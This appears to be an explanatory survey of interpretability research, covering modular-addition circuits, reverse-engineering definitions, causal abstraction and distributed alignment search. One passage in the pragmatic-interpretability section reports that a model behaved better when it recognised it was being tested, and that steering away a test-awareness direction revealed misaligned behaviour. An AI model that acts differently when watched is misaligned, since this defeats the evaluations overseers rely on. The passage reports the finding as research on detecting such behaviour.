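Nanda and colleagues first noticed that activations throughout the network vary periodically as the inputs change, which suggested the algorithm but did not test it. They then examined the weights from the neurons to the output scores and found that the scores depend almost entirely on ten directions in the neurons' activations, one cosine and one sine for each frequency. Along those directions, the activations closely matched cos(*A* + *B*) and sin(*A* + *B*). They then intervened on the network, and the table gives its loss, a measure of error, after each change.

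| Intervention | Loss |
|---|---|
| none | 0.00000024 |
| replace 433 of the 512 neurons' activations with simple formulas in sines and cosines | 0.00000025 |
| keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activations | 0.00000012 |
| remove the ten directions and keep the rest | 5.27 |
| remove everything but the five frequencies from the output scores | 0.00000007 |

Guessing at random among 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73, so the network does worse than chance without the ten directions. The last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because changing the output scores shows little about how earlier parts produced them. The two rows about the ten directions are more informative, because those changes come before the final step. The account is also incomplete, because 79 neurons did not fit a single-frequency formula well and the replacement experiment left them unchanged.

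This case meets all three practical tests to some extent. Anyone can rebuild the function by adding up five cosines for each possible answer and choosing the highest total. Nanda and colleagues fitted such a sum to the network's scores, and it had a lower loss than the network. Removing what the algorithm did not need also reduced the loss. That is a targeted improvement, though a tiny one in a network that was already almost always right.

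For prediction, the best evidence comes from the course of training. A network that gets all its training pairs right may have memorised them or may be adding, and the difference matters greatly for new pairs. Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the output scores at different stages of training and measured the loss on the training pairs. This loss fell during the first 1,400 passes, so the network was learning those pairs without the trigonometric algorithm. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes the loss rose, although the intact network's performance on both old and new pairs hardly changed. The network was switching to the new algorithm well before anyone could have seen this in its answers. But Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies to remove only because they had analysed the finished network, and they say they could not have predicted when the jump in accuracy would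 come.

### A second algorithm for the same task

Not all networks that learn modular addition use this algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on addition modulo 59. Some used the trigonometric algorithm, which the paper calls the Clock. Others placed the numbers on circles in the same way but then used a different algorithm, which the paper calls the Pizza.

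A Pizza network takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on a circle. On a 12-hour clock, 8 and 6 lie at 240° and 180°, and their midpoint is (−0.75, −0.43), inside the circle in the direction of 210°. The midpoint of 1 and 1 is in the opposite direction, at 30°. Both pairs add up to 2 on the clock, and the midpoints of all such pairs lie on one line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network can get the answer by identifying the line closest to the midpoint. The points closest to a given line form two opposite slices, which give the network its name.

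Finding the line doesn't require multiplying the two inputs together, as the Clock does. It takes only sums and absolute values, which ordinary neurons can easily produce. In the example that Zhong and colleagues work out, a network computes

α = |cos *A* + cos *B*|/2 − |sin *A* + sin *B*|/2

and a similar quantity β from the same circle turned by 45°. For 8 and 6, α is 0.32 and β is 0.61. The point (α, β) lies at about 63°, close enough to the 60° of the right answer.

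The Pizza has a weakness that the Clock lacks. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8, so both pairs have the centre as their midpoint. Their sums are 8 and 10, but the Pizza network cannot distinguish the two pairs using this circle alone. More generally, the Pizza's scores are the Clock's multiplied by |cos((*A* − *B*)/2)|, which shrinks as the two numbers approach opposite sides. Zhong and colleagues tested this by altering trained networks so that only one circle remained. The Pizza network's accuracy fell to zero for pairs at particular distances, as expected from the algorithm, while the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on distance. The Pizza network got 32.8% of all pairs right with one circle and 91.4% with three, because the circles are weak at different distances.

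This result strongly supports the argument from different algorithms. Both networks answer correctly when intact, and removing a circle damages both, so neither their answers nor a simple ablation would distinguish them. A good statistical fit might also mislead. With one circle left in the Pizza network, the Clock's formula still explained about 75% of the variance in the output scores. Only comparison with the Pizza's formula, which explained 99%, showed that the Clock's formula was wrong. In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, the Clock's formula explained 95%, which makes it unlikely that their network was a Pizza, although the two measurements used different methods.

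Zhong and colleagues found that networks trained on this task do not reliably arrive at the Clock. The outcome depends on the network's width and on how much it relies on attention, which helps it multiply. Only 34% of their one-layer transformers placed the numbers on clean circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% for transformers with two to four layers. The cut-off for a clean circle was strict, so some of the rest may have used something close to a Clock or a Pizza. Even so, nobody had yet worked out in detail the algorithms that most of these networks used, although the task is one of the simplest in the field.

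The more recent *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) treats the Clock and the Pizza as versions of one procedure related to the Chinese remainder theorem. According to that theorem, for example, the remainders of a number below 15 after division by 3 and by 5 determine the number. Since 59 is prime, a network can only approximate this, using groups of neurons that respond at roughly regular intervals. In one Pizza network, a neuron that responds strongly to a number also responds strongly to the numbers four above and four below it. Whether the two kinds of network share an algorithm then depends on how much detail we count as part of the algorithm. To predict which pairs a one-circle network will get wrong, we need to distinguish the Clock from the Pizza.

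### The microprocessor

Modular addition was a favourable case because the task is simple and its mathematics is well understood. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording raised a more general doubt by applying neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, an early microprocessor whose design engineers already knew. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (Gurushankar and Grover, 2021) recounts the study, in which the processor's "behaviours" were the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

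Jonas and Kording removed transistors one at a time from a simulated microprocessor that ran several games. Removing certain transistors stopped only Donkey Kong, even though no part of the chip is devoted to that game. A transistor does something much more general, such as helping to add two numbers. They also applied common statistical methods to the chip's recorded activity. They had hoped to arrive at something like an engineer's description, with a memory and an arithmetic unit built from adders. They concluded that the analytic methods of neuroscience may not produce meaningful understanding, however much data there is.

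Jonas and Kording's finding about the microprocessor applies partly to neural networks. They could record and remove any transistor, so complete access to an artificial network does not remove the problem. Someone who ablates attention heads one by one and names each after the behaviour that fails is making the same mistake as someone who calls a transistor the "Donkey Kong transistor" because the game fails without it. Nanda and colleagues avoided this mistake by working out from the weights what the parts might compute, and then making changes whose effects this hypothesis predicted.

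Engineers deliberately divided the chip into units, so a method that misses those units has failed. There is no comparable reason to expect training to produce tidy units, so a method that finds none in a neural network may be right.

### Reverse-engineering as minimal intervention

Gurushankar and Grover responded to the microprocessor study by proposing a formal definition of reverse-engineering, which develops Lazebnik's idea that understanding a system means being able to fix it. Their model of a system is a set of connected nodes. Each node stores a symbol and updates it at every time step, using its own symbol and those of the nodes that feed into it. One intervention changes the function that one node computes at one time step. Someone who claims to have reverse-engineered the system must supply a computer program that meets two conditions:

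- Given a desired behaviour, the program outputs the smallest set of interventions that would produce it, or reports that no set up to an agreed size would.
- The program is no longer than an agreed number of bits.

The limit on length excludes a giant table of every possible intervention and its effects. Asking for the smallest set excludes replacing the whole system with another one that behaves as desired, which would take no understanding of the original.

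One of their examples is a network that must deliver two bits, *a* and *b*, to two receivers, although each link can carry only one bit. A shared link in the middle carries the "exclusive or" of *a* and *b*, and each receiver combines this with the bit it gets directly to recover the other. Anyone who understands this design knows that changing the middle link can alter both receivers' outputs, while changing an outer link can alter only one. Another example is the fast Fourier transform, a standard procedure for splitting a signal into frequencies. Its wiring is so regular that, in their analysis, a single intervention can change one, two, four or eight outputs, but never three. A short program can use this rule to find which node to change, without storing the effect of every change.

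Gurushankar and Grover also prove that this kind of reverse-engineering is undecidable in general, which means that no computer program can do it for every system in a sufficiently broad class. Suppose such a program existed, and we gave it a system and a goal behaviour. If it answered that zero interventions were necessary, the system would already have that behaviour, and any other answer would mean that it did not. We could then decide, for every possible computer program, whether its behaviour has a given property. Rice's theorem shows that no method can do this for any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

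The proof rules out a method that works for every system, but Gurushankar and Grover's own examples show that reverse-engineering can still succeed on particular ones. The proof also assumes that a node can store infinitely many different symbols, and they note that the problem becomes decidable if the number is finite. Computers store each activation in a fixed number of bits, so the problem seems to be decidable for the networks people build. But decidability only guarantees that some procedure would eventually finish, possibly after longer than the age of the universe, so it helps little in practice.

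Gurushankar and Grover themselves doubt that minimal interventions matter for artificial networks. Each additional site in a brain may require surgery, whereas overwriting a thousand activations in a network is about as easy as overwriting one. But small interventions have another advantage in a language model, because a broad change is more likely to disturb other behaviours unintentionally. If the goal is repair, it would make more sense to ask for the intervention with the fewest side effects than for the one that changes the fewest nodes.

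### Cost and coverage in large models

Nanda and colleagues' network has about 226,000 weights, based on the dimensions they report. A language model with ten billion weights is more than 40,000 times as large and does far more than addition. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis took a great deal of manual work and that larger models use more and larger circuits. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the approach to other mathematical operations, notes that Fourier transforms are specific to modular addition, so the mathematics also has to change for those operations.

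Networks can be hard to understand fully even when they are small. *AlgZoo*, a collection of models released in January 2026, contains networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters, and it argues that the field is not close to fully understanding them by its demanding standard. It predicts that researchers will have to find models with a few hundred parameters easy before they can fully understand models with billions.

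Those who still aim at full understanding can point to some progress. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) compares two circuits for behaviours of similar complexity. The one from 2022 includes more than two dozen whole attention heads, each with 64 channels, and leaves out the ordinary neurons. The recent one has about half a dozen channels and neurons combined, and a person can often understand such a circuit in a day. However, the recent circuit comes from a model that Gao and his colleagues trained from scratch to have few connections, so the result doesn't yet cover the models people use. Gao also says that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests researchers have devised for explanations.

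*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* answers pessimists by arguing that neural networks should be easier to understand than biology, which biologists have not given up on, because networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built. This is a fair point about access, but the microprocessor had the same properties, and the methods of neuroscience still did not work on it.

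A more basic worry is that there may be nothing compact to recover. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hypothesise that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. This could be true of some behaviours and false of others. Early in training, the network that Nanda and colleagues studied had mostly memorised its answers, so an accurate account of it at that stage would have been close to a list of those answers.

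### Pragmatic interpretability

Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, now runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In late 2025 the team announced that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its goal. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* proposes that researchers instead choose a problem that matters for the safety of future AI and measure their progress on a proxy task, a concrete test on present models that stands in for that problem. It also recommends trying the simplest methods first, including reading what the model writes while it reasons.

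The team gives several reasons for the change. Much of a model's computation now runs through long chains of reasoning and calls to outside tools, which makes its algorithms far more complex. When researchers ablate a component, other components can compensate, which makes the results harder to interpret. Sparse autoencoders, which the team spent much of 2024 working on, reconstruct hidden states with errors that show no sign of disappearing. The team thinks it learned little from reducing these errors and much more from practical tests, such as whether probes built on sparse autoencoder features handle unfamiliar inputs better (they mostly didn't).

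Google DeepMind concludes that researchers can do useful work with a highly incomplete understanding of a model. Its main example comes from the AI company Anthropic, which tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour before release and found that the rate had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's hidden states, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. They had found this direction by comparing a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

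If that is right, the benefits cited in the arguments from new inputs and from repair do not require reverse-engineering. The Anthropic researchers made a targeted change and learned something about how the model would behave when it did not suspect a test, without knowing how it recognises one. Defenders of the demand for reverse-engineering can still say that knowing the algorithm is the surest way to get such benefits.

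The same example also shows the limits of partial understanding. Google DeepMind says it is hard to verify that a change in behaviour comes from suppressing the model's awareness of a test rather than from a side effect of the intervention. Several directions stopped the model from mentioning tests, but not all of them brought back the bad behaviour. A researcher who knew how the model recognises tests would have a better idea of which direction to trust. Gao warns that a fix that works for unknown reasons may suddenly stop working when models change, and Joshi and colleagues give a similar warning about probes.

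Other critics object to measuring research by its payoff. On the Alignment Forum page of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter doubts that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be good for, let alone within ten years. Another answers that most progress comes from small improvements. Historical examples cannot settle this disagreement, because people remember the open-ended projects that succeeded and forget those that led nowhere.

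In its proposal, Google DeepMind calls full reverse-engineering one bet among several and says work on it should continue, as long as researchers also judge it by its results on tasks. Proxy tasks can also test understanding directly. In one study, researchers gave a model a hidden goal, and others who did not know the goal tried to find it. The proposal is about where to put effort, so someone can accept it and still hold that a full explanation would include the algorithm.

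It is harder to say how much of the algorithm an explanation must include. A commenter on Gao's post argues that no human could fully understand a large model, because it contains too much of the world's detail. Even to answer one question with certainty, a person would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the network that could make the answer wrong. The commenter adds that if defenders of the ambitious approach settle for better-supported answers instead of certainty, it is unclear how they differ from the pragmatists. But explanations can meet the demand for reverse-engineering to different degrees. An account of one Pizza circle explains which pairs of numbers that circle gets wrong, even if the rest of the network is not understood. Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5, however useful, explains much less about how that model recognises a test.

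## How to test whether a network carries out an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a mathematical theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed one. Researchers use it to test claims such as "this network adds numbers on a clock face". They treat the network and the proposed algorithm as two causal models, make corresponding changes to both, and check whether the results agree.

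An algorithm can be a causal model because its steps depend on one another. In the Clock algorithm, for example, the combined angle depends on the two input angles, and the answer depends on the combined angle. Geiger, Harding and Icard note that people who debug programs already reason about causes and effects among the variables.

### Two models and two maps

The theory has four ingredients:

- a detailed model *L*, such as a network;
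- a simpler model *H*, such as an algorithm;
- a map τ, which translates states of *L* into states of *H*;
- a map ω, which translates interventions on *L* into interventions on *H*.

*H* is an exact transformation of *L* if, for every intervention *i* that ω translates,

τ(Run(*L* with *i*)) = Run(*H* with ω(*i*))

where "Run" gives the values of all the model's variables once the computation has finished. On the left-hand side, someone intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the final state. On the right-hand side, they translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm with it. The equation requires both orders to give the same result.

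For example, suppose a computer runs a program with a variable called "count", which it stores in eight bits of memory. If someone sets those bits to 00000111, lets the hardware run and reads off the program's variables, the result should be the same as setting "count" to 7 and following the program on paper. Many changes to the hardware, such as cutting the power to half a chip, don't correspond to anything in the program. The map ω leaves these out, so the condition doesn't apply to them.

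Constructive abstraction is a stricter relation that gives each variable of the algorithm its own set of neurons, with no neuron in two sets, and a rule for translating each set's activations into a value of the variable. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) show that any such pairing amounts to three operations: ignoring some neurons, merging each set of neurons into one variable, and merging some of that variable's values. These operations can produce an incorrect model. For example, if two merged values lead to different outputs, the simpler model can no longer predict the output.

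### A network that compares two pairs

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate the theory with a task that psychologists have used to study abstract thought. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether both pairs show the same relation. A pair of circles and a pair of squares do, because the objects within each pair match. Two pairs also show the same relation if the objects within each pair differ. Humans and chimpanzees can learn this task, but other primates have not shown that they can.

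If the objects are four digits *a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₃ and *a*₄, each 0 or 1, the obvious algorithm is:

1. Set *b*₁ to 1 if *a*₁ = *a*₂, and to 0 otherwise.
2. Set *b*₂ to 1 if *a*₃ = *a*₄, and to 0 otherwise.
3. Set *c* to 1 ("same relation") if *b*₁ = *b*₂, and to 0 ("different relation") otherwise.

The network takes the same digits as inputs *x*₁ to *x*₄ and has two hidden layers of four neurons each. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero.

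*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂),  *h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁),  *h*₃ = ReLU(*x*₃ − *x*₄),  *h*₄ = ReLU(*x*₄ − *x*₃)

*k*₁ = ReLU(*h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄),  *k*₂ = ReLU(*h*₃ + *h*₄ − *h*₁ − *h*₂),  *k*₃ = ReLU(*h*₁ + *h*₂),  *k*₄ = ReLU(*h*₃ + *h*₄)

*y* = ReLU(*k*₁ + *k*₂ − 0.99*k*₃ − 0.99*k*₄)

The sum *h*₁ + *h*₂ is 1 if the left pair differs and 0 if it matches, and *h*₃ + *h*₄ is the same for the right pair. The output *y* is 0.01 if exactly one pair differs and 0 otherwise, so 0 means "same relation". The minus signs in the last line are necessary because with +0.99, two differing pairs would give 1.98 instead of 0. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues' general formula for a larger version of the network has minus signs in the same places.

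To compare the two models, we pair *b*₁ with the neurons *h*₁ and *h*₂, *b*₂ with *h*₃ and *h*₄, and *c* with *y*. *b*₁ equals 1 when *h*₁ = *h*₂, and *b*₂ equals 1 when *h*₃ = *h*₄. The second hidden layer corresponds to nothing in the algorithm, so we ignore it.

Suppose the base input is (0, 0, 0, 1) and the source input is (1, 0, 0, 0). The left pair matches in the base but differs in the source. The interchange intervention runs the network on the base input but replaces the activations *h*₁ and *h*₂ with their values from the source run. The corresponding intervention on the algorithm changes *b*₁ from 1 to 0.

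| Run | *h*₁ to *h*₄ | *k*₁ to *k*₄ | *y* | Network's answer | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| base | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | different | different |
| source | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | different | different |
| base with the source's left pair | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | same | same |

The swap turns the answer from "different" into "same" in both models. The network gives the same answer as the algorithm for every base and source, because *h*₁ + *h*₂ and *h*₃ + *h*₄ are still 0 or 1 after any swap, and *y* is zero exactly when they are equal. For the larger version, which compares three shapes instead of two digits, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues checked every swap with a program, including 531,441 cases in which the two comparisons came from different sources.

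The rule for *b*₁ needs a restriction. If we run the network on (0, 0, 0, 0) and set *h*₁ and *h*₂ both to 1, the rule counts the left pair as matching because the two activations are equal. The algorithm then answers "same", but the network outputs 0.02, which means "different". No input can make both neurons positive at once. Constructive abstraction covers only interventions that stay within what inputs can produce, so it does not establish what the network does in any other state.

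Even an algorithm that always gives the right answer can fail the test. With digits, one algorithm that is correct for all 16 inputs compares *a*₁ with *a*₃ and *a*₂ with *a*₄, then compares the results. If the base is (0, 0, 0, 0) and the source is (1, 1, 0, 0), *a*₁ and *a*₃ differ in the source, so under this algorithm, copying their comparison into the base should change the answer to "different". But every hidden neuron is zero for both inputs, so the neurons do not store this comparison, and swapping their values between the inputs cannot change the network's answer.

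### Variables spread across neurons

Someone designed that network so that each comparison would have its own neurons. Training usually spreads information across overlapping sets of neurons, and then swapping neurons can give a misleading result. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with two neurons that compute "and", the function that is true only if both inputs are 1:

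*h*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂
*h*₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂

The network outputs "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is greater than 1.8. The sum is 1.88 for the input (1, 1) and at most 1.28 for the others, so the network is correct for every input.

Suppose the algorithm stores each input in its own variable before combining them, and we pair its first variable with *h*₁. Let (0, 1) be the base and (1, 1) the source. After the swap, both of the algorithm's variables are 1, so it outputs "true". But copying *h*₁ = 0.60 from the source and keeping *h*₂ = 0.94 from the base gives a sum of 1.54, and the network outputs "false".

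The two neurons do contain both inputs, but along axes tilted by 20°. Turning the axes back gives new coordinates:

*g*₁ = 0.94*h*₁ + 0.34*h*₂
*g*₂ = −0.34*h*₁ + 0.94*h*₂

Apart from rounding, *g*₁ equals *x*₁ and *g*₂ equals *x*₂. We can copy *g*₁ = 1 from the source, keep *g*₂ = 1 from the base, and convert back to neuron values. This gives *h*₁ = 0.60 and *h*₂ = 1.28. They add to 1.88, so the network outputs "true", as predicted.

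A function like this, which translates hidden states into coordinates where we look for an algorithm's variables, is called an alignment map. It has to be reversible, so that it changes the description of the network without losing information. We first change coordinates, then pair the new coordinates with the algorithm's variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard call the combined relation abstraction-under-translation and propose it as a definition of what it means for a system to implement an algorithm. The definition has to be relative to a class of permitted maps, such as rotations, because without limits on the map nearly any network would implement any algorithm that solves its task.

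Copying *g*₁ sets it to a chosen value and cuts it off from its usual causes. But copying also changes both neurons, and each still depends partly on the base input, so it is not an ordinary intervention on either neuron. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues accept such operations if they combine in the way ordinary interventions do. Setting two different variables must give the same result in either order, and setting one variable twice must have the effect of the second setting alone. Setting single digits of a number meets both conditions, since we can set the tens digit to 7 and the units digit to 3 in either order, and a second change to the tens digit overrides the first. An operation that flips a variable between 0 and 1 fails the second condition, because doing it twice restores the original value.

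### Distributed alignment search

In the two-neuron example we could work out the rotation by hand. For large hidden states, Geiger, Wu and colleagues find one automatically with a method called distributed alignment search. It works as follows:

1. Choose an algorithm, a layer of the network, and how many coordinates each of the algorithm's variables will get.
2. Pick a base input and a source input. Make the swap in the algorithm, and record the answer it gives.
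3. Run the network on both inputs and apply the current rotation to the two hidden states at the chosen layer. (The first rotation can be arbitrary.)
4. Overwrite the variable's coordinates in the base's hidden state with those from the source, and keep the other coordinates.
5. Rotate back and let the network finish its forward pass.
6. Compare the network's output with the recorded answer, adjust the rotation slightly to reduce the difference, and repeat with new inputs.

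The procedure resembles ordinary training, except that only the rotation changes while the network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed. Some coordinates usually belong to no variable, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes them as holding activity irrelevant to the behaviour. In the original method, researchers must also try different numbers of coordinates for each variable. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a later version that learns these numbers along with the rotation.

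The usual measure of success is interchange-intervention accuracy:

accuracy = (swaps after which the network's output agrees with the algorithm's) / (all swaps tried)

If base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing and the score is ordinary accuracy, the share of inputs for which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. A score of 1 means they gave the same answer after every swap tried. How bad a low score is depends on the task. If each pair is equally likely to match or differ, for example, swapping the left comparison changes the algorithm's answer half the time, so an intervention with no effect on the network would score 0.5.

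*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this method "what-then-where" because researchers first propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. As in a probing study that starts from a concept, researchers can find only what they thought to look for.

### Rotations in trained networks

Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied the method to a small network they had trained to compare pairs of objects, each a list of random numbers. The network answered correctly even for objects that were not in its training data. They compared three hypotheses about what the network computes before it produces its answer. The table shows the best scores in the first hidden layer.

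| Hypothesis | After a rotation | Best block of neurons | Neurons closest to the rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| It compares both pairs | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| It compares the left pair only | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| It stores which object comes first | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The third column of the table comes from an exhaustive search over blocks of neighbouring neurons. For the last column, Geiger, Wu and colleagues replaced the learned rotation with the nearest assignment of whole neurons. Neither approach produced a convincing match. Someone who had looked only at sets of neurons would have concluded that this network does not use the obvious algorithm.

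With a rotation, the hypothesis that the network compares both pairs fit almost perfectly in the first layer. Its score was at most 0.67 in the second layer and close to chance in the third, presumably because the network had combined the comparisons by then.

A high score for "the left pair matches" might also arise if the coordinates stored both objects and later layers compared them. To check this, Geiger, Wu and colleagues learned a second rotation inside the coordinates they had found and looked for the identity of the first object. The scores were about 0.5, so the network seems to store whether the objects match without storing the objects themselves.

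These scores are the best of three runs, measured on the same examples that the search had used to find the rotation. A thorough enough search might therefore make a network appear to match an algorithm that it doesn't carry out. The researchers tested this by running the search on untrained networks with random weights. The search could not raise the score above chance in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. The trained networks had hidden layers of 16 or 32 neurons, so this is unlikely to explain their results, but it is a more serious concern for larger models.

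The check inside the coordinates led to a different conclusion for BERT. Geiger, Wu and colleagues used a version trained to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs from it by a single word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies "A man is talking to someone in a car", but if both sentences contain "not", the second implies the first instead. Their algorithm has one variable for whether the sentences contain a negation and one for whether the first word implies the second, as "taxi" implies "car". The algorithm scored 1.00 in the ninth layer.

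This time the second rotation split the coordinates for "the first word implies the second" into one part for each word, with scores of up to 0.98. The hidden state apparently contained the two words but not yet the relation between them. Swapping both words also swaps their relation, so the intervention still had the predicted effect. Even a perfect score therefore did not show that the network had already computed this relation at that layer.

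### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, also replaces activations with those from other inputs, but it uses replacements that should make no difference if the hypothesis is correct. It then measures how well the network still performs. In the network that compares digits, *h*₁ and *h*₂ are 1 and 0 for the left pair (1, 0), and 0 and 1 for the left pair (0, 1). The algorithm treats both pairs as "different", so swapping these activations should not change the output, and it doesn't.

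Interchange interventions can also test whether the output changes when it should. Causal scrubbing replaces activations only with ones that are equivalent under the hypothesis, so a hypothesis under which no two inputs are equivalent would pass automatically. Causal scrubbing is better at detecting when a hypothesis leaves out distinctions the network uses. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues argue that both methods, along with ablation, steering and several others, are special cases of causal abstraction.

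### Approximate abstraction

Few networks match a simple algorithm perfectly. According to Millière and Buckner, research on large language models aims in practice for approximate causal abstraction, which allows some disagreement between the network and the algorithm. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues say that measuring it requires choosing how to score the disagreement after one intervention, how often to try each intervention, and how to combine the scores into one number.

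In an example from arithmetic, the detailed model adds whole numbers and the simpler one adds only multiples of ten, so the translation rounds every number down to a multiple of ten. For 17 + 15, the detailed model gives 32, which rounds down to 30, while the simpler model adds 10 and 10 and gets 20. This error of 10 occurs whenever the last digits add up to ten or more, which is the case for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits. The average error is therefore 4.5, but the largest is 10. Someone who cares about the worst case would judge the simpler model more harshly than someone who cares about the average.

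Interchange-intervention accuracy is an average of this kind, where each swap scores 1 if the outputs agree and 0 if they don't. A score of 0.8 could mean that the network always follows the algorithm on some kinds of input and never on others, or that it occasionally departs from the algorithm on all kinds.

The algorithm with the highest score does not always give the best explanation. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a network that compares pairs correctly, except that it treats one particular pair of different objects as the same. We could raise the score to 1 by writing this exception into the algorithm. But the network would then carry out the algorithm perfectly, and we could no longer say that it had mistaken one object for the other. Harding's third condition for representation requires that such mistakes be possible. To describe the network's response as a mistake, we have to prefer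 the simpler algorithm, despite its lower score.

### Finding the inputs on which an interpretation holds

In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) developed a way to find where an imperfect interpretation works. They first discard inputs that the network gets wrong, so that its ordinary errors don't count against the interpretation. They then choose an algorithm and an alignment map, for instance with distributed alignment search.

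Li and colleagues next test pairs of inputs, calling two inputs compatible if swapping in both directions has the effect that the algorithm predicts. They look for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are compatible, and may repeat this on the remaining inputs. Finding the largest group would take too long, so they build groups step by step from promising inputs. Finally, they train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

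Their simplest test used GPT-2 small, an early language model, which they had trained to judge whether

(*p* and *q*) or *r*

is true, where *p*, *q* and *r* are comparisons between tokens in the prompt. They deliberately began with an algorithm whose only variable was the final answer. At one place in the seventh layer, it scored about 0.78.

The method divided the inputs according to whether "*p* and *q*" was true. When it is false, the answer depends only on *r*, so a place in the network that stores only *r* will look as if it stores the answer. If *p*, *q* and *r* are independent and each is true half the time, such a place should score about 0.81, close to what Li and colleagues measured. Swaps within the other group also succeeded, but this is weak evidence, because when "*p* and *q*" is true the answer is "true" whatever the value of *r*, so changing *r* cannot produce an error.

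Li and colleagues therefore added "*p* and *q*" to the algorithm as a separate variable and repeated the procedure, which revealed *p* in an earlier layer. This recovered the full expression in its original form. The model might instead have computed the logically equivalent "(*p* or *r*) and (*q* or *r*)", but the interventions indicated that it did not.

In a second test, the language model Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then answered a question such as who had filled the cup. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by its position in the list. Only 24% of pairs of inputs were compatible. The hypothesis held when the answer was in one of the first three statements or the last, and mostly failed in between. Earlier researchers had found the same pattern by checking each position, so the method can recover a known result.

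A classifier given only the position could also sort new prompts. Interchange-intervention accuracy was 90% on the prompts where it predicted the hypothesis would hold, compared with 98% for a classifier that used sparse autoencoder features. The features therefore seem to carry information beyond position about when the hypothesis holds.

The third test was about where Llama-3.1-8B stores the language that people speak in a city. Li and colleagues looked for coordinates that could be swapped to change the language without changing other facts, such as the time zone. On new examples, these coordinates scored only 14.3%. The method found two groups with scores of about 98%, one mainly of English-speaking cities and the other mainly of Spanish-speaking ones. These high scores mean little by themselves, because when both cities have the same language, the algorithm predicts that a swap won't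 change the answer, and an intervention with no effect would score just as well. The groups do show that swaps between languages mostly failed. Li and colleagues likewise conclude that the coordinates do not represent language in general.

Selecting inputs by whether an interpretation works on them can make the interpretation look better than it is. Testing the classifier on new inputs reduces this risk, because the boundary between the groups must then follow a pattern that also holds for those inputs. But a person must first choose the task and the algorithm, and Li and colleagues have mostly tried the method with one variable at a time. The method also cannot explain the network's mistakes, because it leaves out inputs the network gets wrong.

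### What a high score licenses

According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, once we have shown that a network implements an algorithm, we can control the network in the algorithm's terms. For example, we can make it treat two different objects as the same and correctly predict how its answer will change. They find it hard to see what more we could demand of a causal explanation of one precisely defined behaviour of one network at one time.

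Geiger, Harding and Icard still deny that every true claim that a network implements an algorithm explains much. In one example, a circuit uses all four digits to work out in a single step whether two pairs show the same relation (both match or both differ). It also works out whether the left pair matches, but never uses the result. A reversible map can recover the comparison of the right pair from these two results, so by their definition the circuit implements the algorithm that compares each pair separately. But setting the left comparison then means rewiring the step that computes the final answer. Many people would say that the circuit doesn't really use the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard attribute this reaction to what we expect from a good explanation, and they keep their definition.

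One argument for reverse-engineering a network is that an explanation should help us predict what the network will do in untested cases. We may also want to know how it will change with further training. A high score on one set of inputs does not show that an explanation can predict either of these, and it does not settle which inputs belong to a task with no exact boundaries, such as summarising a text.

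Geiger, Harding and Icard think an algorithm is more likely to apply to new inputs if the variables we have found are part of how the network itself works, which a complicated map may not ensure. They cite some evidence that finding variables helps with prediction. In a 2025 study by Jing Huang and colleagues, variables located with linear maps helped to predict how language models would handle variants of a task, such as checking whether a price lies between two numbers when the currency changes.

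In the network that compares pairs, a researcher could replace a pair of shapes with a pair of arrows. If the network follows the algorithm in general, two arrows pointing the same way should put the coordinates for that pair into the state that means "match", and swapping those coordinates should change the answer as before. If either prediction fails, the coordinates represent sameness only for the kinds of object the researcher had already tested.

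## Why the match between network and algorithm needs limits

Whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which alignment maps we permit. If we permit every reversible map, a match almost always exists, so we learn very little about the network by finding one.

### The rock that runs every program

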